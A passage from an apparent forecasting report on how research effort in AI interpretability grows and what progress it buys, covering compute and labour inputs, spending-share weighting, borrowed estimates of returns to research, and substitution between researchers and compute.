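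Forecasters could use that sample to estimate interpretability's share of non-capability research compute. A project's chance of selection depends on its compute, so the estimate is the fraction of sampled projects that are about interpretability. If 9 of 30 projects were about interpretability, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% interval from roughly 17% to 48%. A year of fortnightly samples would contain 780 descriptions and narrow the interval to about three percentage points either side. In practice it would narrow less, because the same large projects would keep appearing.

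The definitions would still bias the result. Dean and Larsen class compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. These rules are sensible for enforcing a slowdown, but they would tend to undercount interpretability, which often uses little compute and sometimes helps to improve models.

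### The cost of tools

Published papers can also be used to estimate compute from the bottom up, by adding up the amount used for each tool. Suppose a company had a million H100-equivalents, used half of them for research and development, and gave 6% of that half to safety. Its safety researchers would have 30,000 chips, which could supply the 576 chip-hours for the main training stage of the Gemma 3 27B natural language autoencoder in just over a minute. These company figures are illustrative, but the gap is so large that the compute for one published training run clearly can't be used to estimate a laboratory's total interpretability compute. It leaves out failed runs, earlier training stages, unpublished experiments, and the compute needed to use the tool afterwards.

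Storage can be a substantial cost too. Researchers often save a model's activations to disk so they can reuse them to train sparse autoencoders. If one layer produces 5,000 numbers for each token and each number takes two bytes, a token needs 10 kilobytes. A billion tokens then need 10 terabytes for one layer, or 500 terabytes for 50 layers. A team that recomputes the activations each time needs much less storage but more chip time, so counting only chip time would overstate the difference in effort between that team and one that saves them.

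### Money

Money pays for researchers and compute, so adding it as a third input would count them twice. For example, a grant that funds two researchers is already included in R as two researchers. Spending data can still fill gaps where headcounts are missing and help determine how much weight each input should get.

Announced funding can exceed what is spent on interpretability research in a given year. A three-year grant should be spread over three years, and a start-up may spend much of its venture capital on sales or keep it in the bank. A database of grants may also miss some forms of public support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that Congress fund interpretability through agencies including the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Besides grants and prizes,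 it suggests tax credits, promises to buy successful products, and research agreements with companies. These are only recommendations, and the memo proposes no sums, so it can't be used to estimate funding. According to the memo, the government may also first need a clearer idea of which companies are making sufficient interpretability efforts.

Forecasters should divide spending on compute by the price of compute in the same year before calculating its growth, because prices change. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by May 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, so a university group with an unchanged compute budget could rent about 23% fewer chip-hours. Over longer periods, however, chips have become around 30% more cost-effective each year.

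### Combining the inputs

Researchers and chip-hours have no common unit, but their growth rates can still be combined:

g_R = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here g_R is the log growth rate of research effort, each g is the log growth rate of one input, and each s is that input's share of total spending. The shares add up to 1.

Strictly, the weights should be elasticities. If effort R depends on labour L and compute C, a small proportional change in R is the elasticity of R with respect to L times the growth of L, plus the same for C. These elasticities can't be observed directly, but they can be inferred from a laboratory's budget if it minimises its costs.

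Suppose it pays a wage w for each researcher and a price c for each unit of compute, and looks for the cheapest way to reach a given level of effort. If the last dollar spent on researchers added more to effort than the last dollar spent on compute, the laboratory could move a dollar from compute to researchers and get more effort for the same money. At the cheapest combination, no such move helps, so

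(∂R/∂L) / w = (∂R/∂C) / c

If m is this common value, then ∂R/∂L = mw, and the elasticity of effort with respect to labour is (∂R/∂L) × L/R = m × wL/R. The elasticity for compute is m × cC/R. Since m/R is the same in both, the elasticities are in the same ratio as spending on labour, wL, and spending on compute, cC. If doubling both inputs doubles effort, the elasticities add up to 1, and each equals that input's share of spending. The forecaster can define R so that doubling both inputs doubles it, because λ already accounts for the losses from parallel work. Including those losses in R would count them twice.

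As an illustration, take a team of 50 researchers who cost $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. The team also rents 1,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour, which costs about $17.5 million. Labour makes up 59% of the total, or roughly 60%. If labour grows by 30% a year and compute by 100%, the calculation is:

| Input | Spending share | Annual growth | Log growth rate | Contribution to g_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
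| Labour | 60% | 30% | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| Compute | 40% | 100% | 0.693 | 0.277 |
| Research effort | 100% | 54% | 0.435 | 0.435 |

Research effort grows by about 54% a year, or by a factor of 8.8 over five years. Averaging the ordinary percentages would wrongly give 58% a year and a factor of 9.8.

The shares won't usually stay at 60% and 40%. If wages and chip prices don't change, a year of this growth lowers labour's share to 49%. A common solution is to average the shares at the start and end of each year, which here raises g_R from 0.435 to 0.458.

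### When spending shares mislead

The argument depends on the laboratory being free to choose its inputs. An interpretability team inside a large company may receive a fixed allocation of chips and be unable to trade a vacant post for more. If the allocation is too small, extra compute would help more than its share of the budget suggests. In the example, if compute takes 40% of spending but its true elasticity is 0.6, effort grows by 68% a year. If a team has plenty of chips but can't find experienced people to hire, the elasticity of compute might be only 0.2, and the same headcounts and chip counts would then imply growth of 42%.

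University budgets are also hard to interpret, because a doctoral student may cost far less than a company researcher with similar skills, and a company may donate compute. The budget then reflects stipends and gifts rather than what each input adds. Valuing labor and compute at market prices makes the shares more comparable, but the group's mix of inputs may still be inefficient. Contracts also take time to change, so a laboratory that signed for chips two years ago may have a mix it wouldn't choose today.

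Even for capability research, outsiders don't have good data on these shares. Cunningham and colleagues say that how labs divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models is among the biggest unknowns that companies could help settle. Experiments and running AI models both appear on the compute bill, but chips that run AI research assistants should be counted as AI labour. Including them in experimental compute as well would count them twice.

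### The inputs to capability research

The growth of compute for AI capabilities is better documented. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth each year. These estimates are based partly on the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which tripled in each of those two years, and they allow for chips becoming more efficient. The world's stock of AI computing power about tripled in 2025.

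Estimates of compute growth depend on what is counted. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But sales count only additions to the stock, while researchers can also use older chips and have to wait for new ones to be installed. Epoch AI puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's total includes the chips that serve its customers, so its research compute may have grown by more or less than fourfold.

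The table below applies the same formula to both fields, with labour at 60% and compute at 40% throughout. Only the threefold and fourfold growth rates for compute are estimated from data. The staff growth rates, the spending shares and the whole interpretability row are illustrative.

| Field | Staff, growth per year | Compute, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
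| Interpretability | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Capabilities, compute growing like the world stock | 2-fold | 3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Capabilities, compute growing like OpenAI's | 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Capabilities, with faster hiring | 3-fold | 4-fold | 3.4-fold |

Capability research probably spends a larger part of its budget on compute. With a compute share of 70%, doubling staff and quadrupling compute each year would multiply effort by about 3.2 instead of 2.6.

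The comparison also helps check the interpretability row. If a company's total compute quadruples every year while its interpretability team's compute only doubles, the team's share halves each year. A team that kept its share would have four times as much compute each year, and its effort would about double even if its staff grew by only 30%. Independent researchers don't get a share of a company's compute, so a forecast for the whole field should measure them and company teams separately before adding the two together.

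## Estimating how much progress growing effort buys

A forecaster could estimate the return to research, r, for interpretability from yearly series for knowledge and effort. Neither series exists yet, so for now any value of r has to come from another field. Published estimates for other fields range from about 0.25 to more than 3, so the forecast depends heavily on which field interpretability resembles.

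### The return as a ratio of growth rates

Write g_I for the growth rate of the knowledge stock and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. The basic equation, divided by I, is

g_I = θ R^λ I^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_I = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln I

The time derivative of ln R is g_R and that of ln I is g_I, so differentiating gives

d(ln g_I)/dt = λ g_R − β g_I

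Once the growth of knowledge has settled, the left-hand side is zero, and

g_I / g_R = λ/β = r

Two growth rates are therefore enough for a first estimate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method because the estimate assumes that growth has already settled at a steady rate.

Each doubling of effort eventually multiplies the stock of knowledge by 2^r, so knowledge doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and less than doubles if r is below 1.

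In research on AI algorithms, r = 1 is also a threshold, because better algorithms can increase research effort. In the simplest model, a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency, A, can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Effort then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up without outside help if λ is larger than β (r above 1), stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

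Interpretability knowledge doesn't produce its own researchers in this way, so r = 1 isn't a threshold. Progress can even be faster with a lower r if effort grows fast enough. When effort grows by 60% a year and r = 0.5, knowledge eventually grows by 30% a year, compared with 20% when effort grows by 10% and r = 2.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It found a similar pattern in agriculture and medicine. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that productivity measures in those fields kept growing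 at the same rate while the number of researchers rose sharply.

For the whole US economy, they used total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. It grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, so the naive estimate of r is 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32 if λ is 1.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when r is high. Chip density doubled about every two years, a log growth rate of 0.35 per year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over roughly 45 years, a log growth rate of only 0.064 per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Each researcher contributed far less to the growth rate than in the 1970s, but output still grew much faster than effort.

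Bloom and colleagues measured research effort across the whole economy by dividing total US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, their proxy for researchers' wages. They divided by wages so that a pay rise wouldn't count as more research.

This correction assumes that average researcher quality stays constant over time. But college graduates in 1949 were very different from those in 2015, and Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2023) that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one. If a growing field draws in people less suited to research, effective effort grows more slowly than the corrected spending. For illustration, if average quality had fallen by 1% a year, effort would have grown by about 4.15% a year instead of 5.15%, and the naive estimate would rise from 0.27 to 0.34.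 Interpretability forecasters face the same problem when they count trainees as full researchers.

### Disputes over whether ideas are getting harder to find

Some critics object to measuring research productivity by percentage growth, as Bloom and colleagues do, and the OECD describes the choice of metric as central to the dispute. When β = 1, for instance, a team of constant size becomes less productive in percentage terms but stays equally productive by a simple count of what it adds. The two sides can still make the same forecast, because the forecast depends on the fitted exponents.

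Another objection comes from *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 paper that the blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *研究開発の収益の上昇*. It finds that firms generate productive ideas as fast as before, but that the ideas go out of date twice as fast. The paper accepts that researchers can exhaust a narrow technical area, such as packing more transistors onto a chip. It attributes slow productivity growth to new ideas becoming harder to turn into gains for the whole economy.

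Faster obsolescence affects r less than one might expect. If knowledge loses value at a rate d, the growth equation becomes

g_I = θ R^λ I^(−β) − d

If d is constant, growth still settles at λ/β times the growth of effort, because the discovery rate rises enough to make up for the loss. But while d is increasing, growth falls below that level, so a naive estimate made during those years is too low.

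Interpretability tools also become outdated when they don't work on a new kind of model. Tests on a panel of fixed target models don't measure this loss, so it belongs in the difficulty elasticity, δ. Lowering r to account for it as well would count it twice.

Erdil and colleagues raised a statistical objection to the whole-economy result. They added random shocks to the equation, fitted it to Bloom and colleagues' data, and got an r of about 0.25. But they could not rule out that λ was zero (p = 0.13), which would mean the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. When they resampled the data 100 times, six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slowed progress.

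The two series rise so closely together that the data can hardly distinguish an effect of research from a shared trend, so this result doesn't show that research is useless. As Erdil and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with other reasons to think that λ is well above zero can still accept the estimate of r. The output measure is also weak, because productivity is itself estimated with a model. For China, one set of assumptions about real GDP gave productivity growth of 3.6% a year, and another gave about zero.

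### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. They measured output by efficiency, which is how little computation or data a program needs to reach a given result.

| Field | Method | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is positive | 0.27 |
| Computer chess | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
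| Linear programming | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and it needs a long series. The Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with whatever data are available. The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals.

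The chess estimate uses the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test each proposed change by playing large numbers of games. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computation, which gave them 255 observations. They measured effort by the number of tests the project completed each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, and here they did find an effect of effort (p = 0.004).

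The naive method would have put r at 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the testing by 23%. The fitted exponents imply that the same growth in testing would support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, so the engine was still improving much faster than it could sustain. Progress also came in jumps, including a large one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to evaluate positions.

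The Bayesian estimates are much weaker. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data. A single observation narrowed that range considerably but couldn't test whether the equation suited the field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the software estimates as reason to prepare for accelerating progress, while calling the evidence inconclusive.

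### Estimates for AI research

Eth and Davidson examined acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues cite this work and Erdil's as evidence that AI software progress would not accelerate without additional feedback, such as AI systems that do research. In the notation used here, this claim means that β is above zero, which is compatible with r being above or below 1. In the follow-up *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden also allow for limits to how efficient software can become, and r can't stay constant all the way up to such a limit.

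How one measures effort makes a large difference. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first counted papers, and their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all came out above 1. They then tried a measure based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Log growth rates were about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of language-model training. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, so

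r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Both measures miss ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that effort outside the big companies grows more slowly than effort inside them. If so, a broader measure would show slower growth in effort, and r would be higher.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar figure with newer data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. With that value, they calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on an index of AI capabilities raised research effort by 15%.

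Cunningham and colleagues say their calibration is rough. The estimates of staff growth range from doubling to tripling, and they cover all employees, not just researchers. If staff doubled and the two inputs had equal weight, r would be 1.23. The calibration also leaves out the labour of AI systems, which was probably small when other researchers made the efficiency estimate in 2024. By July 2026, however, OpenAI was reporting that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster now, and the naive formula is unreliable just after a jump like that.

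### How fast do algorithms improve?

The numerator is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some cover all of training, while others cover only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The table shows what each estimate would imply if effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied r |
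|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pre-training, all published models | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The highest figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. The lowest two come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which investigated the sources of the gains.

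Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the changes individually cut compute by less than half. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

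Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. A new rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data also helped more at larger scales. The two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

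Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of scale dependence and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they varied one thing at a time, but their transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation. The training needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is faster than their slow rate for small models would suggest. Part of the difference may be that they left improvements in training data out of their total.

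If they are right, growing compute produced much of the measured progress by making existing ideas more valuable, and a forecaster who credits it all to research effort will overestimate r. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for ones that would use it.

The same thing could happen in interpretability, since natural language autoencoders may work better on larger models even if nobody improves the method. The panel of test models should therefore include at least two sizes. If a new tool cuts the hours per explanation by half on the small model and by four-fifths on the large one, there is no single rate of progress to put into the equation.

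### Why the return is hard to identify

The equation has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of the stock, and random variation raises that minimum. An annual interpretability panel that began in 2027 would produce its fourth measurement in 2030.

More years of data don't help much in estimating λ and β separately if effort and knowledge both grow steadily, because any value of λ then fits the data as long as β rises with it. Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two series multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ². In the US data ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three or four independent ones. The ratio r = λ/β is much easier to estimate, which is why economists often report only that.

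Interruptions in the trend in research effort are useful for estimating how much that effort contributes to progress. Interpretability may be easier to study this way than national economies, because a single hiring freeze or large grant can noticeably change the field's total effort. Recording the dates of such events would help forecasters.

But effort also follows success. People joined the work on sparse autoencoders when it looked promising, and Google DeepMind's team moved away when the results disappointed. Effort and progress would have moved together even if the extra researchers had made no difference. Erdil and colleagues warn that this feedback can bias an estimate in either direction, and they found no good way to correct for it in chess.

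The usual correction is to find something that changes effort for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. For example, a late chip delivery might leave one interpretability team short of compute for six months. Ho and Whitfill propose creating such variation deliberately by randomly assigning researchers' compute budgets. A funder with a few dozen similar projects could do this, although it would measure the immediate response to compute better than the long-run return.

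The forecaster also has to decide whose effort to count. In a new field, the number of specialists can grow far faster than the total number of people whose work contributes to it. If interpretability staff grew by 30% a year and the wider group by 15%, the narrow count would give roughly half the r of the broad one. To forecast what happens when funders hire more interpretability researchers, the forecaster should use the narrow count and assume that help from the rest of AI research continues at its past rate.

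### A borrowed range for interpretability

The software estimates are the most suitable to borrow, mainly because software efficiency and the interpretability stock are both measured against a fixed task, while national productivity is not. Software efficiency is the reciprocal of the resources needed for a fixed result, and the interpretability stock is the reciprocal of the expert hours needed to explain a fixed panel. Interpretability is also a young field whose methods change every few years, as computer vision and reinforcement learning were in the 2010s.

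Interpretability may have a lower return than those two fields had, for two reasons. Stockfish's developers share one test for whether a change helped. Interpretability researchers have had no equivalent, so more of them are likely to pursue the same dead end at the same time, which lowers λ. The published estimates are also probably biased upward, because returns can only be estimated for fields with measurable progress. Bloom and colleagues had to leave out the falling price of light, a famous success, because they couldn't work out which research had contributed to it. Fields with no clear measure of output are even less likely to be included.

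A reasonable starting point for particular safety questions is a median r of 0.8, with an 80% range from about 0.3 to 2. These numbers come from estimates for other areas, and the exact limits are judgement calls. The median is close to the chess estimate and a little below the estimates of about 1 for AI research. The bottom of the range is near the estimates for the US economy and for small language models, and the top is near the estimate based on tenfold efficiency growth. If the logarithm of r is normally distributed, this range implies a 38% chance that r is above 1 and about a 2% chance that it is as high as the estimate for SAT solvers.

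For full reverse-engineering, a median of about 0.5 seems more sensible. The task is closer to medical research, in which scientists study a complicated system that nobody designed part by part. Medical progress has only kept its earlier pace, even though the number of researchers has grown.

Short forecasts require a separate value for λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier economic estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85, and the estimate from chess is 0.39. A borrowed value of 0.5 is near the middle of the economic range and, with r = 0.8, gives a β of about 0.63.

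All of this assumes that researchers and compute grow together. If compute stayed fixed and had a weight of two-thirds, the return to extra labour would fall to a third of r under Ho and Whitfill's formula. Whether labour can make up for missing compute is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from AI companies and got a different answer from each.

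### Why short forecasts depend on the current growth rate

The derivative found earlier also gives the speed at which growth approaches its long-run rate. Write g* for that rate, r × g_R. Then

dg_I/dt = β g_I (g* − g_I)

When g_I is close to g*, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of about β g*, which equals λ g_R, so the gap halves in ln 2 / (λ g_R). If effort grows by 50% a year, g_R is ln 1.5, or 0.405. With λ at 0.5, the gap halves in about 3.4 years (0.693 / 0.203). For chess, the same formula gives about eight years, which is most of the period that Erdil and colleagues studied. This explains why the naive method did so badly there.

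For steadily growing effort, the equation has an exact solution. If g₀ is today's growth rate of knowledge, then after t years

(I(t)/I(0))^β = 1 + β g₀ (e^(λ g_R t) − 1) / (λ g_R)

The table uses this formula to show how many times larger the stock would be after five years if effort grew by 50% a year and λ were 0.5. The current growth rates are illustrative and continuously compounded.

| Current growth of knowledge | r = 0.32 | r = 0.8 | r = 2 |
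|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 30% a year | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 60% a year | 4.1 | 10.1 | 27.9 |

If knowledge is growing slowly today, varying r across the whole borrowed range changes the five-year result only from 1.7 to 2.2. With r fixed at 0.8, moving from the slowest current growth rate to the fastest changes it from 2.0 to 10.1. For a five-year forecast, repeating the panel after a year to find the current growth rate could well be more useful than a better estimate of r. r matters more over longer periods, or if progress is already fast. When effort grows slowly, its influence takes even longer to appear, with a half-life of 7.6 years at 20% growth a year.

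## Choosing the shape of the function

The basic equation treats research effort as one quantity and lets knowledge grow forever, though more slowly if ideas get harder to find. Other equations fit the limited interpretability data just as well, and some give very different forecasts, so for now a forecaster has to run several and see where the choice changes the forecast.

### When compute can replace researchers

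The earlier formula for combining researchers and compute gives each a constant weight, so 1% more labour always adds the same percentage to effort, however scarce compute becomes. A more general formula, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution, drops this assumption:

R = [a L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is labour and C is compute, both as multiples of today's amounts, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes R = L^a C^(1−a), which is the constant-weight case. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add. When σ is 0, a laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra compute add nothing.

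Suppose the weights are equal, σ is 0.5 and compute stays at today's level. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, so

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

Ten times the labour gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the effort. Even unlimited labour, which removes the first term, only doubles effort. With λ at 0.5, those increases in effort would speed up current progress by 35% and 41%.

The table shows research effort for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

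| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 5.9 | about 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

A shortage of people can hold back a field in the same way. If interpretability staff grew by 30% a year and compute doubled every year, after ten years there would be 14 times as many people and 1,024 times as much compute. Effort would be 119 times today's level if σ were 1, but only 27 times if σ were 0.5.

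### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI companies from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the data ran from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher. The size of this response reveals σ:

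ln(C/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. If compute per researcher rises by 2% whenever the relative wage rises by 1%, σ is 2. The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

In a second version of the model, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so the number they can run depends on research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. Adding training compute to the regression lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to fixed proportions.

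The two versions disagree because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies were also spending a growing share of their money on compute. Companies that spend a growing share on an input are probably using it in place of labour if it is getting cheaper, but probably have no good substitute for it if it is getting more expensive.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, also cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Calculating compute prices differently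 lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the boundary between substitutes and complements.

### Other evidence on compute bottlenecks

Economists have many estimates of σ for labour and capital in the wider economy, including one of about 0.7 for US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons not to apply them to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of about two, and they account for additional workers but not better ones. They are also mostly short-run estimates, and organisations can find better uses for extra labour when they have time to rearrange their work. Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

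It also argues against the frontier-experiments version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against strict fixed proportions, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough for every kind of advance. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

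Careful thought can replace testing in some subjects but not in others. Cunningham (2025) points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that thought helps a great deal if the space of possible ideas has some structure. If the value of each idea is unrelated to the value of similar ones, researchers have to test them all. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, treats better judgement as a way to get more progress from each unit of experimental compute.

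Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice the labour raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the two cases much better, because effort would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 4.6 times as high in the second. The answer about increasing both inputs gives λ, which the forecaster needs to convert progress into effort.

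### How much weight compute should get

The formula also needs a value for a. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated the weights from computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They related each model's improvement over a standard baseline to the computing power used and the team's skill. To measure skill, they trained a neural network that used the records of a paper's authors to predict its citations and the standing of its journal or conference.

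With both vision tasks pooled, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30% faster progress. The two elasticities add up to between 0.42 and 0.47. This sum corresponds to λ in the basic equation and is close to the borrowed value of 0.5. Across all the models, compute's share of the total was between 29% and 44%, while equipment and software account for less than 20% of research spending in most other areas of US science and engineering. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1.

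These weights come from one field and predate today's language-model laboratories. If compute stayed fixed and σ were 1, a compute weight of 0.35 would give extra labour about 65% of the full return r, roughly twice as much as the two-thirds weight in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that r itself would probably be lower if compute stopped growing.

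### Which case fits interpretability

Much interpretability research uses models small enough for a university to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most detailed circuit work has used even simpler models, often with only a few layers.

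Whitfill and Wu's first version better describes a team that studies the same open model every year, since that team can run more experiments as chips get cheaper. A team that must explain each new frontier model needs larger experiments every time, as in their second version. For instance, a natural language autoencoder costs more to train for a larger model. The forecaster can count this extra cost in σ or in the difficulty elasticity δ, but shouldn't count it in both.

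Large models also create practical obstacles. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of chip memory, spread over several machines. Their service, NDIF, runs large open models on shared hardware so that many researchers can experiment on the same copy. Sharing reduces the need for compute, but it can't give outsiders the weights of a closed model. Outsiders who study closed models therefore need a third input, access, which neither people nor chips can replace.

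It makes sense to forecast the two kinds of work separately. There are no estimates of σ for interpretability, but reasonable judgement calls are σ = 1 for research on fixed open models and σ = 0.5 for research that has to keep up with the frontier. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) is similarly uncertain how easily AI research tasks can replace one another, and so draws σ at random between 0 and 0.83. In that model, knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining. Knowing σ might also add little to an interpretability forecast if staff and compute grow at similar rates.

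### A problem of unknown difficulty

For a safety question with a threshold, the forecaster may care more about the chance of crossing the threshold by a given date than about the size of the knowledge stock.

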